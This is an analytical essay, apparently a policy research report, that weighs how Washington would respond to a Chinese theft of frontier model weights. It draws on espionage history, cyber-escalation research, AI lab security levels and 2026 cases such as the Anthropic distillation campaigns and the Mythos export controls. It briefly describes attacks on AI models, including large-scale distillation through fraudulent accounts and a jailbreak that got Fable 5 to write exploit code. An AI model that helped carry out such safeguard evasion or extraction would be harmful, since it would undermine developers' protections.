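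A lab would be easier to harden than the telecom networks, which belong to many companies and contain a lot of old equipment. In AI 2027, the government has a contract with one company and can send its own staff there. The scenario's quick hardening is therefore more believable than Salt Typhoon alone would suggest. Its quick retaliation has less support. In 2015 and again in 2025, officials were preparing sanctions but held them back because they wanted something from Beijing. Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Axios that past administrations have commonly done this during economic negotiations.

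### Soviet atomic espionage

The closest historical parallel to stealing a frontier model is the Soviet theft of the atomic bomb's design. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. At least two other people at Los Alamos, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, also passed information. The first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of the American one. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

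The US government learned about the spying gradually. In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with documents that exposed another British physicist, Alan Nunn May. The story became public in February 1946, while Congress was writing a law on atomic energy, and it helped the members who wanted strict secrecy. The resulting Atomic Energy Act put nuclear information under tight government control and ended sharing even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb.

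The United States is not known to have punished Moscow for the theft. In June 1946, four months after the scandal broke, it proposed putting atomic energy under international control, with the Soviet Union taking part. The Soviets rejected the plan.

The Soviet bomb itself was a much bigger shock. The Soviet Union tested it on 29 August 1949, an American weather plane picked up radioactive debris on 3 September, and President Truman told the public on 23 September. In July, the CIA had still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. The test set off a fierce argument among Truman's advisers about whether to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. On 31 January 1950, 130 days after announcing the Soviet test, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to proceed.

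Fuchs's exposure came too late to explain that decision. American codebreakers had identified him around September 1949 from old Soviet telegrams. He confessed in Britain a week before Truman's order, and police arrested him two days after it. The argument over the hydrogen bomb had begun the previous autumn and did not depend on knowing about Fuchs.

But the espionage did speed up the American hydrogen bomb programme. Fuchs had done early work on the bomb at Los Alamos, so American officials worried that the Soviets might already be building one. A Pentagon memo in February 1950 argued that they could even be ahead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for an all-out effort, and in March Truman made the programme a matter of the highest urgency. Fuchs's arrest also wrecked talks on restoring nuclear cooperation with Britain.

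The United States punished people it could reach. It tried Julius and Ethel Rosenberg for conspiracy to commit espionage and executed them in 1953.

The Soviet test was probably a trigger, in the strict sense, for the hydrogen bomb decision. The theft contributed indirectly, because without it the test would have come later. The test was not the only cause of the arms race. Truman had ordered a study of expanding bomb production in July 1949, before the test, and the largest rise in military spending came only after the Korean War began in June 1950.

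American officials saw a rival's sudden new capability, raced in response, and learned only afterwards how much theft had contributed. This order of events looks more like the AI Futures Project's later scenario than like AI 2027.

### Research on cyber escalation

Political scientists have also collected incidents in bulk, because a few famous cases could mislead. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness found 111 publicly known cyber incidents between rival states, meaning pairs of countries with a history of disputes, from 2001 to 2011. Only 20 of the 126 pairs were involved. Valeriano and Maness later extended the data with Benjamin Jensen. A Cato Institute paper by Valeriano and Jensen covers 272 operations from 2000 to 2016, of which a little over half were espionage. Few of the operations sought a dramatic, decisive effect. Cyberattacks did not tend to provoke further cyberattacks, but they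 didn't deter them either.

These counts leave out incidents and responses that stayed secret. If the United States secretly damaged a Chinese server in retaliation for a theft, the data would show a theft with no response. Because open fighting is hard to hide, the figures are stronger evidence that cyber incidents rarely lead to it than that states rarely retaliate in secret.

Experiments avoid the problem of secrecy because researchers see every choice. In 2019 Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider published experiments in which Americans read about an attack on their country. The damage was always the same, but it was caused by a cyberattack, conventional weapons or a nuclear weapon. People were less willing to retaliate with force after the cyberattack. In another experiment, described in *Warring from the virtual to the real*, Kreps and Das found that support for retaliation was higher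 when Democrats and Republicans agreed on who was responsible.

Earlier results from Valeriano and Jensen's group are less clear-cut. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reports a survey experiment in which 800 respondents chose to limit escalation about 43% of the time, and their answers seemed to depend on what kind of government was involved. After more simulations and surveys, Jensen and Valeriano (2019) concluded in *What do we know about cyber escalation?* that cyber operations give leaders an "offramp", a way to respond without military force.

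If so, the retaliation in AI 2027 may be less dramatic than it sounds, because the President picks a cyberattack, the kind of strike the public seems to mind least. When Sukin and others asked Americans to compare military strikes that differed in their weapons, casualties and effectiveness, cyberattacks were the most popular type even with the other features held constant. Lawfare's *Managing Escalation Under Layered Cyber Deterrence* also describes polls in which Americans preferred proportional responses. It is hard to say what would be proportional to copying a file. The nearest equivalent would be to steal a Chinese model, which would not be worth much if American models were better.

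Officials may not think like survey respondents, so Schneider also studied a series of wargames that the US Naval War College ran with government officials and experts between 2011 and 2016. In five of six games, players launched cyberattacks only after conventional fighting had started, because they feared escalation.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, describes a larger game in which 580 players handled a crisis between two nuclear-armed states. Some teams had a secret way to hack the other side's nuclear command system, and some knew that their own system had a weakness. The teams with the secret hack posed the greater danger, because they became overconfident and planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. Fear about a weakness did not make players rush to use nuclear weapons. A White House with an AI that can do the work of thousands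 of expert hackers at once might become overconfident, as the teams with the hack did.

Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan offer the best-known explanation of why states hold back. In a 2019 article, which the Saltzman Institute (2025) summarises, they argue that cyber operations are poor tools of escalation for four reasons. A state may not have a usable cyber weapon when it wants to retaliate, because hackers first have to find a way into the target. The effects are uncertain and often small. Using a cyber weapon also has drawbacks, such as losing access that was supplying intelligence. Finally, because cyberattacks usually do limited damage, the victim seldom sees a reason to respond with conventional military force.

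Better AI hackers would weaken the first of these reasons. The United States launched its June 2019 cyberattack on Iran the same day that Iran shot down the drone, so it can act quickly when it has prepared access in advance. In AI 2027, the United States and China try to sabotage each other's data in 2026, which would give them time to prepare. The second reason still applies in the scenario, where the President's attacks achieve little at first.

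Healey and Jervis (2020) accept that cyber operations have worked as a pressure valve since the end of the Cold War, but argue that this depends on fairly stable relations between the states, and that in a crisis the same operations could start or worsen a conflict. They worked as a valve in 2019, when President Trump called off an air strike on Iran and a cyberattack went ahead instead. A race in which each side fears permanent defeat would be a very different situation from that one.

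*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) describes how a state that finds an intruder in its networks during a crisis may think an attack is coming and strike first, because spies and saboteurs break in by similar methods. It also acknowledges that academic studies have found little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation. In *Escalation dynamics in cyberspace*, Lonergan sees a similar narrow danger where hacking threatens nuclear command systems, though she thinks secrecy usually gives leaders time to cool down.

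*Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock 2026) is the most direct recent challenge to earlier research. It reports survey experiments with cadets at the US Military Academy, some of whom read about attacks that the responsible state could deny, such as cyberattacks or attacks by proxy groups. The cadets were more likely to want an escalatory response to deniable attacks than to open ones, but the responses they chose were milder. If this applies to stolen weights, earlier research may underestimate how often Washington would retaliate but be about right that its retaliation would be limited. However, presidents may decide differently from cadets, and the experiments dealt with attacks, not theft.

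### Would a frontier model be different?

An obvious objection to this evidence is that the stakes were lower in these cases. Personnel files like those held by OPM and phone records are useful to spies, but they can't decide a war or let China overtake the United States, whereas officials in AI 2027 believe that the leading AI might.

China has stolen American military technology before. At the Senate hearing in September 2015, Senator Joe Manchin complained that two Chinese fighters closely resembled the F-22 and F-35, and asked why the government had not taken hard action. The Deputy Secretary of Defense agreed that China had stolen information from defence contractors and that this information had helped it develop weapons. He said the Pentagon had hardened the contractors' systems and was still considering other options. Prosecutors also charged Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who had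 helped hackers steal aircraft designs, and he pleaded guilty in 2016.

The comparison is limited because a country with stolen fighter plans still needs many years to build the aircraft, while DeepCent has Agent-2 running within weeks.

The atomic bomb is a better test, since many people in 1949 did think it could decide a war. Some Americans wanted to attack before the Soviet Union had many bombs. In August 1950 the Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war to secure peace. The White House disowned the speech, and the Air Force suspended the head of its Air War College for similar remarks. Truman built more and bigger bombs rather than retaliate.

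By the time Truman knew about Fuchs, though, the Soviets had already tested their bomb, and punishment could not undo that. The President in AI 2027 has a chance to slow DeepCent down before it benefits much from the theft. Iran's nuclear programme may be a closer comparison. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and American bombers struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran's first centrifuges were based on designs that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had stolen in the Netherlands in the 1970s, but Washington wanted to stop Iran from building a bomb, not to punish that theft.

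So the United States will use sabotage, and even force, against a capability it considers intolerable. But Iran had no nuclear weapons and little economic power over the United States. China has nuclear weapons and controls materials that American industry needs, so the fear of counter-retaliation that held Clapper back would apply at least as strongly to the theft of Agent-2. So would the desire to protect intelligence sources and trade deals.

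The norm that governments may spy on each other would probably restrain the United States less after a theft of model weights. Even in 2015 it didn't decide the response, because Obama's officials concluded that the OPM breach was too big for the usual rules and then failed to agree on what to do. Their patience seems least likely to be repeated. They lost little by waiting for Xi's visit to end, since the stolen files could not be recovered and the delay did not help China use them. If DeepCent is using Agent-2 to speed up its research, every week of delay gives it another week of faster progress, and a president who thinks sabotage will work only this month has a reason to act without months of meetings.

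The experiments don't help much in predicting how people would react to the theft of model weights, because participants judged attacks that had already caused damage, not the copying of a file that might let a rival win later. People who see little reason to fight over a cyberattack on a power station might feel differently about losing the lead in AI, or they might see even less reason to fight over a theft with no victims and no visible damage.

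The Iranian case also weakens the theft's role in the plot. If Washington attacks DeepCent because it fears what China could do with a powerful model, it would have much the same reason to attack if DeepCent's engineers had trained the model themselves.

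## How Washington has responded when AI capabilities were taken

Washington has dealt with several cases in which someone took, or appeared to take, AI technology from an American company. An engineer copied Google's plans for its AI data centres. Chinese companies trained their models on the outputs of American models. Officials suspected that a company with ties to China had been using an American model that was exceptionally good at hacking. None of these is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights, but they resemble the plot of AI 2027 more than thefts of personnel files or phone records do, because they involved AI technology.

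### The Google engineer

In May 2022, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files about the company's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together to train a model. According to prosecutors, he pasted the text into a note-taking app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those to a personal account. Over about a year he took more than 2,000 pages, far too little data to set off an alarm for large transfers.

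During the same period, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at an American office so he would appear to be at work. Google became suspicious in December 2023, about 18 months after the first upload. The FBI arrested him in March 2024, and in January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

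Economic espionage means stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, so prosecutors didn't have to show that Beijing had asked for the files. They relied partly on Ding's application to a Shanghai government talent programme, in which he wrote about helping China match international standards in computing infrastructure. As in the OpenAI listening-device case, the US government pursued the employee it could arrest, and it is not known to have imposed any penalty on China.

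The case is a poor guide to how fast anyone would notice a theft today, because Ding started copying before ChatGPT existed, when few people in Washington were thinking about AI labs as targets. It is better evidence of how Washington responds, because AI had become a national priority by the time of the trial and the response was still a criminal case against one man.

### Sixteen million exchanges

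Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling the company's Claude models through over 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through commercial resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with other customers' traffic to hide them.

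MiniMax accounted for almost four fifths of the exchanges, according to the counts in AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*.

| Company | Exchanges | What it was after | How Anthropic traced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | step-by-step reasoning | data attached to the requests led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | agents that reason, use tools and write code | data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff |
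| MiniMax | over 13 million | agents that write code and coordinate tools | the same kind of data, the infrastructure used, and timing that fitted the company's product plans |

In a June 2026 letter, Anthropic attributed a bigger campaign to operators linked to Alibaba, with 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts. That is about 1,150 exchanges per account, compared with roughly 670 in the earlier campaigns. One busy programmer could reach either figure, which is why a distiller benefits from having thousands of accounts.

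Anthropic could trace these campaigns because every request passed through its servers. It could compare network addresses, payments and timing across thousands of accounts, and it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within a day. A distiller has to keep querying the company's models, which gives the company repeated chances to notice. A thief who has the weights never needs to contact the company again, so the theft would be harder to detect and attribute.

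A distiller also gets much less than someone who steals the weights. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens of answers (a guess, and probably a generous one for short questions), the three companies collected about 32 billion tokens in total, or about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, released in late 2024. Training on these answers can teach a model valuable skills such as reasoning or using tools, but the distiller still has to train a capable model of its own first.

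Whether this counts as theft is disputed. Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, but objects to the use of fraudulent accounts and the breach of its terms. Fortune (2026) asked where the line falls between theft and standard industry practice. The question is awkward for Anthropic, which had agreed the year before to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Anthropic also stood to gain from the accusation, since it used the campaigns to argue for tighter controls on chip exports. The counts come from Anthropic's own records and outsiders can't check them, though its interest in export controls isn't a reason to doubt them.

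### What the government did about distillation

OpenAI also complained. That February, it told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers, according to Just Security. The government now had detailed accusations from leading American developers that named companies. Over the following nine months it took mostly mild steps, and it imposed the harshest one on Anthropic.

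| Date in 2026 | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| April | Two House committees open a joint investigation into Chinese AI models | finished in November |
| 2 June | The President signs an order inviting developers to show new frontier models to the government before release | adopted, but voluntary |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for foreign access to two Anthropic models | adopted, then withdrawn after 18 days |
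| September | The NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency publish a joint advisory | adopted, but it binds no company |
| 20 November | The House committees publish their report | recommendations only |

The obvious penalty for a Chinese AI company is being put on the Commerce Department's Entity List, an export blacklist. Sellers need a licence to supply listed companies with American technology. The department added no one to the list between October 2025 and mid-July 2026, the longest gap since 2008, according to Center for Strategic and International Studies figures reported by S&P Global (2026). So the government didn't blacklist DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax in the first five months after Anthropic named them.

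The trade truce with Beijing seems the best explanation for this gap, which began at about the same time. The truce had also led the administration to drop its planned sanctions over Salt Typhoon. A lack of staff or interest at the department could have contributed. Doubt about the evidence is an unlikely reason, because the gap began months before the accusations and covers every kind of offence.

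The November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee uses much stronger language. Its foreword says that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap", and the committees conclude that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. The committees had held classified briefings and closed-door roundtables and questioned three American companies (Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor) about their use of Chinese models.

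That sentence about Beijing goes further than the public evidence. Anthropic traced the requests to researchers and staff at particular companies, and the committees cite federal investigations that also found Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. None of this shows that the Chinese government ordered the distillation. The committees do show that Beijing funds these companies and wants Chinese open models to spread, and a classified annex may contain more. But a political document attributed the actions of Chinese companies to Beijing in a single sentence, and officials might do the same just as easily after a theft of weights.

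The committees' recommendations are milder than their rhetoric. They fall into five groups: build American alternatives to cheap Chinese models, find out which Chinese models American organisations are running, share information about threats, penalise illicit extraction, and set lasting rules with allies. Only the fourth would punish anyone, and its inclusion suggests that the committees thought the distillers had so far faced very little punishment.

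The committees also think Washington responds too slowly. "The warning came early," the chairmen write of both Huawei and Chinese drones. "The response came far too late." They recall that the House Intelligence Committee warned about Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, in 2012, and that Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove its equipment years later.

A theft of weights could still provoke a stronger response than distillation has, because distillation involves no single moment when the President learns that a model has been taken. But the committees describe the loss from distillation much as AI 2027 might, as a stolen capability that is helping China catch up, and they recommend almost nothing resembling the US response in that scenario.

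### The suspicion about Mythos

In June 2026 the government moved much faster, and a suspicion about China may have been part of the reason.

Mythos is a line of Anthropic models that are exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. When Anthropic introduced the first version in April, it gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before hackers got similar tools. But Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since.

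On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Trusted partners got Mythos 5, and the public got Fable 5, the same model with strong safeguards against hacking.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

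Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, that it had received no specific details of the government's concern.

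The next day Albergotti (2026) gave a possible reason in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, a report for the news site Semafor. One person familiar with the matter told him that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Albergotti didn't know which group, how it had got in or how the White House had found out. Anthropic told him that the White House had not brought up Chinese access when they discussed the controls.

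On 15 June the Washington Post published a fuller account, citing two unnamed White House officials. Some weeks earlier, the administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that were to receive Mythos. Anthropic then disclosed that about 50 more already had access. It took several days to name them, and officials meanwhile began to consider export controls, according to Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*. The names included a South Korean telecommunications company that officials believed had ties to China. Anthropic revoked the company's access, as Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* recounts, but the officials stayed angry.

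If the Post's sources are right, the "China-linked group" got access as an Anthropic customer, not by breaking in. This happened before 9 June, so the group must have been using the earlier version of Mythos, not the two models the order covered.

The Post did not name the company. Taiwan's TechNews reports in *擴大名單惹怒華府？* (2026) that attention in South Korea turned to SK Telecom, which had recently announced early access to Mythos. SK Telecom denied any connection with China, and South Korea's other two large carriers said they were not involved either, according to 서's *앤트로픽 AI 수출통제에 韓 통신사 의혹* (2026).

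It is well established that Anthropic gave Mythos to organisations whose names the government had not yet seen, and fairly well established that a Korean carrier was among them. Anonymous officials allege that the carrier had meaningful ties to China. There is no public evidence that it passed anything on to China, and nobody has alleged that Mythos's weights left Anthropic. The forecasting site FutureSearch estimated a roughly 20% chance that a China-linked organisation had meaningful access. If that is about right, the suspicion was probably false, though American intelligence may know more than a forecaster working from public reports.

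### The jailbreak

The administration's public explanation was about a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, and it didn't involve China. David Sacks, an adviser to the President, wrote on 13 June that the government had learned of this jailbreak. He alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the problem minor and refused to fix it.

The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on older and weaker models. Several of them found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit code, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. Anthropic ran the test itself and had a strong incentive to make the jailbreak look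 harmless. But if the result is correct, someone who broke Fable 5's safeguards this way gained nothing they could not already get elsewhere.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive. He also confirmed, S&P Global reported, that no other department had reviewed the order. The law doesn't require that review for this kind of order, a letter informing one company that it needs a licence.

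The legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence in a short list of countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to all foreigners. He also didn't explain what a military intelligence service would do with the models. It is also doubtful that letting someone query a model counts as exporting it, because the user never receives the weights. According to the essay, Commerce will probably answer that a user could distill the model, which would make access nearly as good as a copy. On that theory, officials could treat a distillation campaign much like a theft of weights, though they have not treated the Chinese distillers that way.

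Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick on 18 June for the factual basis of the order. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, lists their twelve questions, including whether other models had the same capabilities and whether anyone had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily. They wanted answers by 26 June.

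### How access returned

On 26 June, two weeks after the order, Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 remained unavailable. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks" and found the safeguards appropriate. He kept the right to change the list at any time.

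He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks and computing power for research. Bove (2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*) describes the result as a fragile truce.

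### Did the suspicion about China trigger the order?

The timing suggests that the jailbreak prompted the export controls. Officials had been considering controls for weeks because of the Korean company but had imposed none, and Anthropic had already cut the company off. Officials then acted within three days of Fable 5's release, after hearing from Amazon. Fable 5 also came back only after Anthropic had dealt with Amazon's jailbreak technique.

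But the terms on which access returned suggest that the worry about customers was also real. "Diversion" is the export-control term for goods that end up with someone other than the approved buyer. It fits a customer who might share access with China much better than it fits a jailbreak. If the jailbreak of Fable 5 had been the only concern, there would have been little reason to restrict Mythos 5, since its users were already permitted to do what Fable's safeguards block. Anthropic also kept consulting the government about which partners should get Mythos 5 after the controls ended.

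Most likely, the jailbreak determined when the order came, and suspicion about China helped make it so broad. A milder government, or one that trusted Anthropic more, might have asked only for Fable 5 to be fixed. This is an inference from anonymous reports and a few phrases in letters, and a single internal White House document could disprove it.

### Fast against Anthropic, slow against China

In June 2026, the government shut off two of the most capable models in the world. It did not publish its evidence or have other departments review it beforehand, and it may have been mistaken about what the evidence showed. The episode suggests that Washington does not always wait for proof, and that doubts about attribution would not necessarily hold a President back for months.

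But Washington gave this order to an American company. Lutnick only had to send a letter, and the company obeyed within hours. China had no reason to retaliate, and no trade negotiation was at risk. The order was also easy to reverse, and it was largely reversed within 18 days. Washington could not undo a cyberattack on a Chinese data centre in the same way. A 20% chance that China has access to a model may well justify closing that access for two weeks, but it does not come close to justifying sabotage.

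In the Mythos case, the evidence of Chinese involvement was weak, yet the response was drastic. The evidence in the distillation campaigns was better and the companies involved were Chinese, but months passed without a blacklisting. Over these few months, the strength of the response depended much less on the quality of the evidence than on whom the government could act against with few consequences for itself.

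Anthropic's relations with the administration were also unusually bad, so its case is a limited guide to how Washington would treat other labs. In February the President had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not loosen contract terms that barred their use in domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which R Street notes had never happened to an American company before. Anthropic was fighting the label in court when the June letter arrived. Sacks denied any connection between the disputes. He may be right, but the White House might have given more than 90 minutes to a lab with which it had better relations.

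## What a theft would change in security, military ties and the race

Even if Washington detected the theft, blamed China and decided to respond, the theft would count as a trigger only for changes that would otherwise have come clearly later or not at all. In the scenarios, a theft leads to tighter security at the labs, closer ties between the labs and the military, and a faster AI race. Some of these changes were already happening in late 2026, with no known theft of a frontier model's weights.

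### Hardening takes about a year

Dean estimates that going from SL3 to SL5 would take about twelve months, even as a top government priority. The accompanying timetable puts OpenBrain's protection of its weights at 3.3 in December 2026, 3.8 in April 2027, 4.3 in August and 5 in December. The theft happens in February, so an all-out Chinese operation could still succeed for most of the next ten months.

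More money would probably not shorten the time needed to reach SL5 by much. At the Berkeley workshop, only 6 of 27 participants thought a government that made AI security its top defence priority, with a budget of over $100 billion, could bring a whole frontier project to SL5 in under six months, and 15 disagreed. The ten participants in Dean's later session put the chance of a data centre the size of OpenAI's Stargate project reaching SL5 before 2028 at 41.5%.

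Even in the scenario, a government can tighten security at its leading lab without losing a model first. Nobody steals DeepCent's weights, yet it too goes from security level 3 to level 5 during 2027. Dean expects it to get there a few months before OpenBrain, although his table gives both companies the same month. China's leaders fear American sabotage and keep much of their computing power at a single site, which is easier to guard.

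American labs are private competitors, however, and each has reason to avoid costs that its rivals don't bear. In the Berkeley poll, 17 of 27 respondents agreed that no company would reach SL5 unless the law required or strongly encouraged it and the government helped.

Tighter security would mainly hinder research. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, says labs would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more strictly and restrict employees' access to sensitive information. Mehta (2026) writes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these measures could slow the development of new models.

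Dean expects the number of OpenBrain employees with access to its most important recent secrets to fall from 2,000 in December 2026 to 300 in April 2027, and to 100 by the end of 2027. Cutting off 85% of these people within four months would cripple an ordinary lab, but OpenBrain can keep working because AI does so much of its research. By June 2027 in AI 2027, removing every remaining human would slow the company's research by only half. A real lab that tightened security before automating this much would lose more research progress, so it has a reason to delay the strictest measures.

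### What the labs had done by late 2026

Dean's forecast that the leading American lab would be at about level 3 in December 2026 has held up well. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report in which two people familiar with recent security reviews put both companies at or just below that level. Anthropic disputes the description of the reviews, saying that RAND carried them out without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that state attackers who use previously unknown flaws are "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and that no frontier developer could yet stop them.

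The labs had also been defending themselves against spies. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, describes several measures, mostly from another Financial Times report:

- OpenAI has hired from the CIA, put up turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and separated its private meeting rooms from its public ones. An FBI veteran of nearly 24 years has run its corporate security since August 2025.
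- Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. It also vets employees and limits their access to sensitive systems.
- Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter. Even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

Anthropic also wrote, in the filing for its stock market listing, that people using false identities had been applying for jobs there. Smaller incidents like this seem to have been enough to prompt some security improvements. The recorder in OpenAI's conference room may have sped up that company's improvements, but OpenAI had hired its security chief a year before staff found the device.

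But the labs were slow to improve their security. Some OpenAI employees were already worried about the company's security before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Several former employees were not surprised when OpenAI disclosed the recorder in October 2026. Warnings alone had presumably not been enough to make the company protect itself better by then.

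A theft therefore isn't needed to get labs to level 3, but it might be needed to get them to level 5 quickly. It is much easier to install turnstiles and vet staff than to cut researchers off from the outside world and from each other's work, and the hardest steps need the government's help. The shock of losing a frontier model could persuade companies and officials to accept the stricter measures.

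A shock other than a theft could have the same effect. Faisal also reports that on 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency warned that unpublished discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. The labs now hold secrets that could endanger banks and the government's own communications, so Washington has a strong reason to guard them before anyone steals a model. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, already wants the government to require the labs to do more.

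### Military ties

Military ties depend even less on a theft. In June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and the following month it gave Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts with the same ceiling, seeking models for military and administrative work. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks, while Anthropic was losing government business over the limits it put on military use. The Pentagon contract also comes before the theft in AI 2027. A theft would be more likely to change what the military does at a lab. For instance, the military might place counterintelligence officers on the lab's security team. Labs that already employ former spies and have security terms in their contracts could take in such officers quickly, which makes the fast response in AI 2027 more believable.

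### Stolen weights without enough chips

In AI 2027, DeepCent still progresses at half OpenBrain's pace six months after the theft, mainly because it has 10% of the world's AI computing power while OpenBrain has 20%.

Stolen weights would give DeepCent AI researchers, but it has a greater shortage of chips for experiments and training. In June, OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3, the successor to the stolen model, and 25% for experiments. DeepCent could run as many copies of a similar model with about 12% of its own computing power, but it would have half as many chips for testing the copies' ideas and training the next model.

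Real Chinese companies have had trouble running their own models. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. A shortage like this would matter less for a stolen model, since Beijing could reserve the model for research and serve no customers. Beijing could also order several companies to pool their chips, as it does in the scenario.

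A stolen model also goes out of date quickly. OpenBrain trains Agent-2 almost continuously and updates its weights every day, so the stolen copy is behind by the next morning. DeepCent has to continue the training itself.

Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that the weights reveal the model's architecture but little else about how the developer made it, unless the lab trained the model on its internal documents, in which case a thief could ask it for the secrets. He says a stolen frontier model adds little if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, but is worth much more if the developer hasn't released it and it greatly speeds up AI research. Agent-2 meets both conditions. A publicly available model meets at most the second, and a rival could pay for access to it or distill it instead of stealing it.

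### A smaller gap than in the scenario

In AI 2027, China is about six months behind the United States before the theft. Published estimates of the real-world gap mostly compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is a rough proxy for the gap between the two countries, though the best open-weight model in December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as a given open-weight model on an index of several tests. The research group Epoch AI averages the gap between open-weight and closed models since January 2026 on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, separates benchmarks with public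 questions from those with private ones.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Dean | DeepCent with the best internal American models, before the theft | about 6 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro with public closed models, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | best open and closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | length of tasks, September 2026 | about 4.4 months |
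| *How far behind are open models?* | public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

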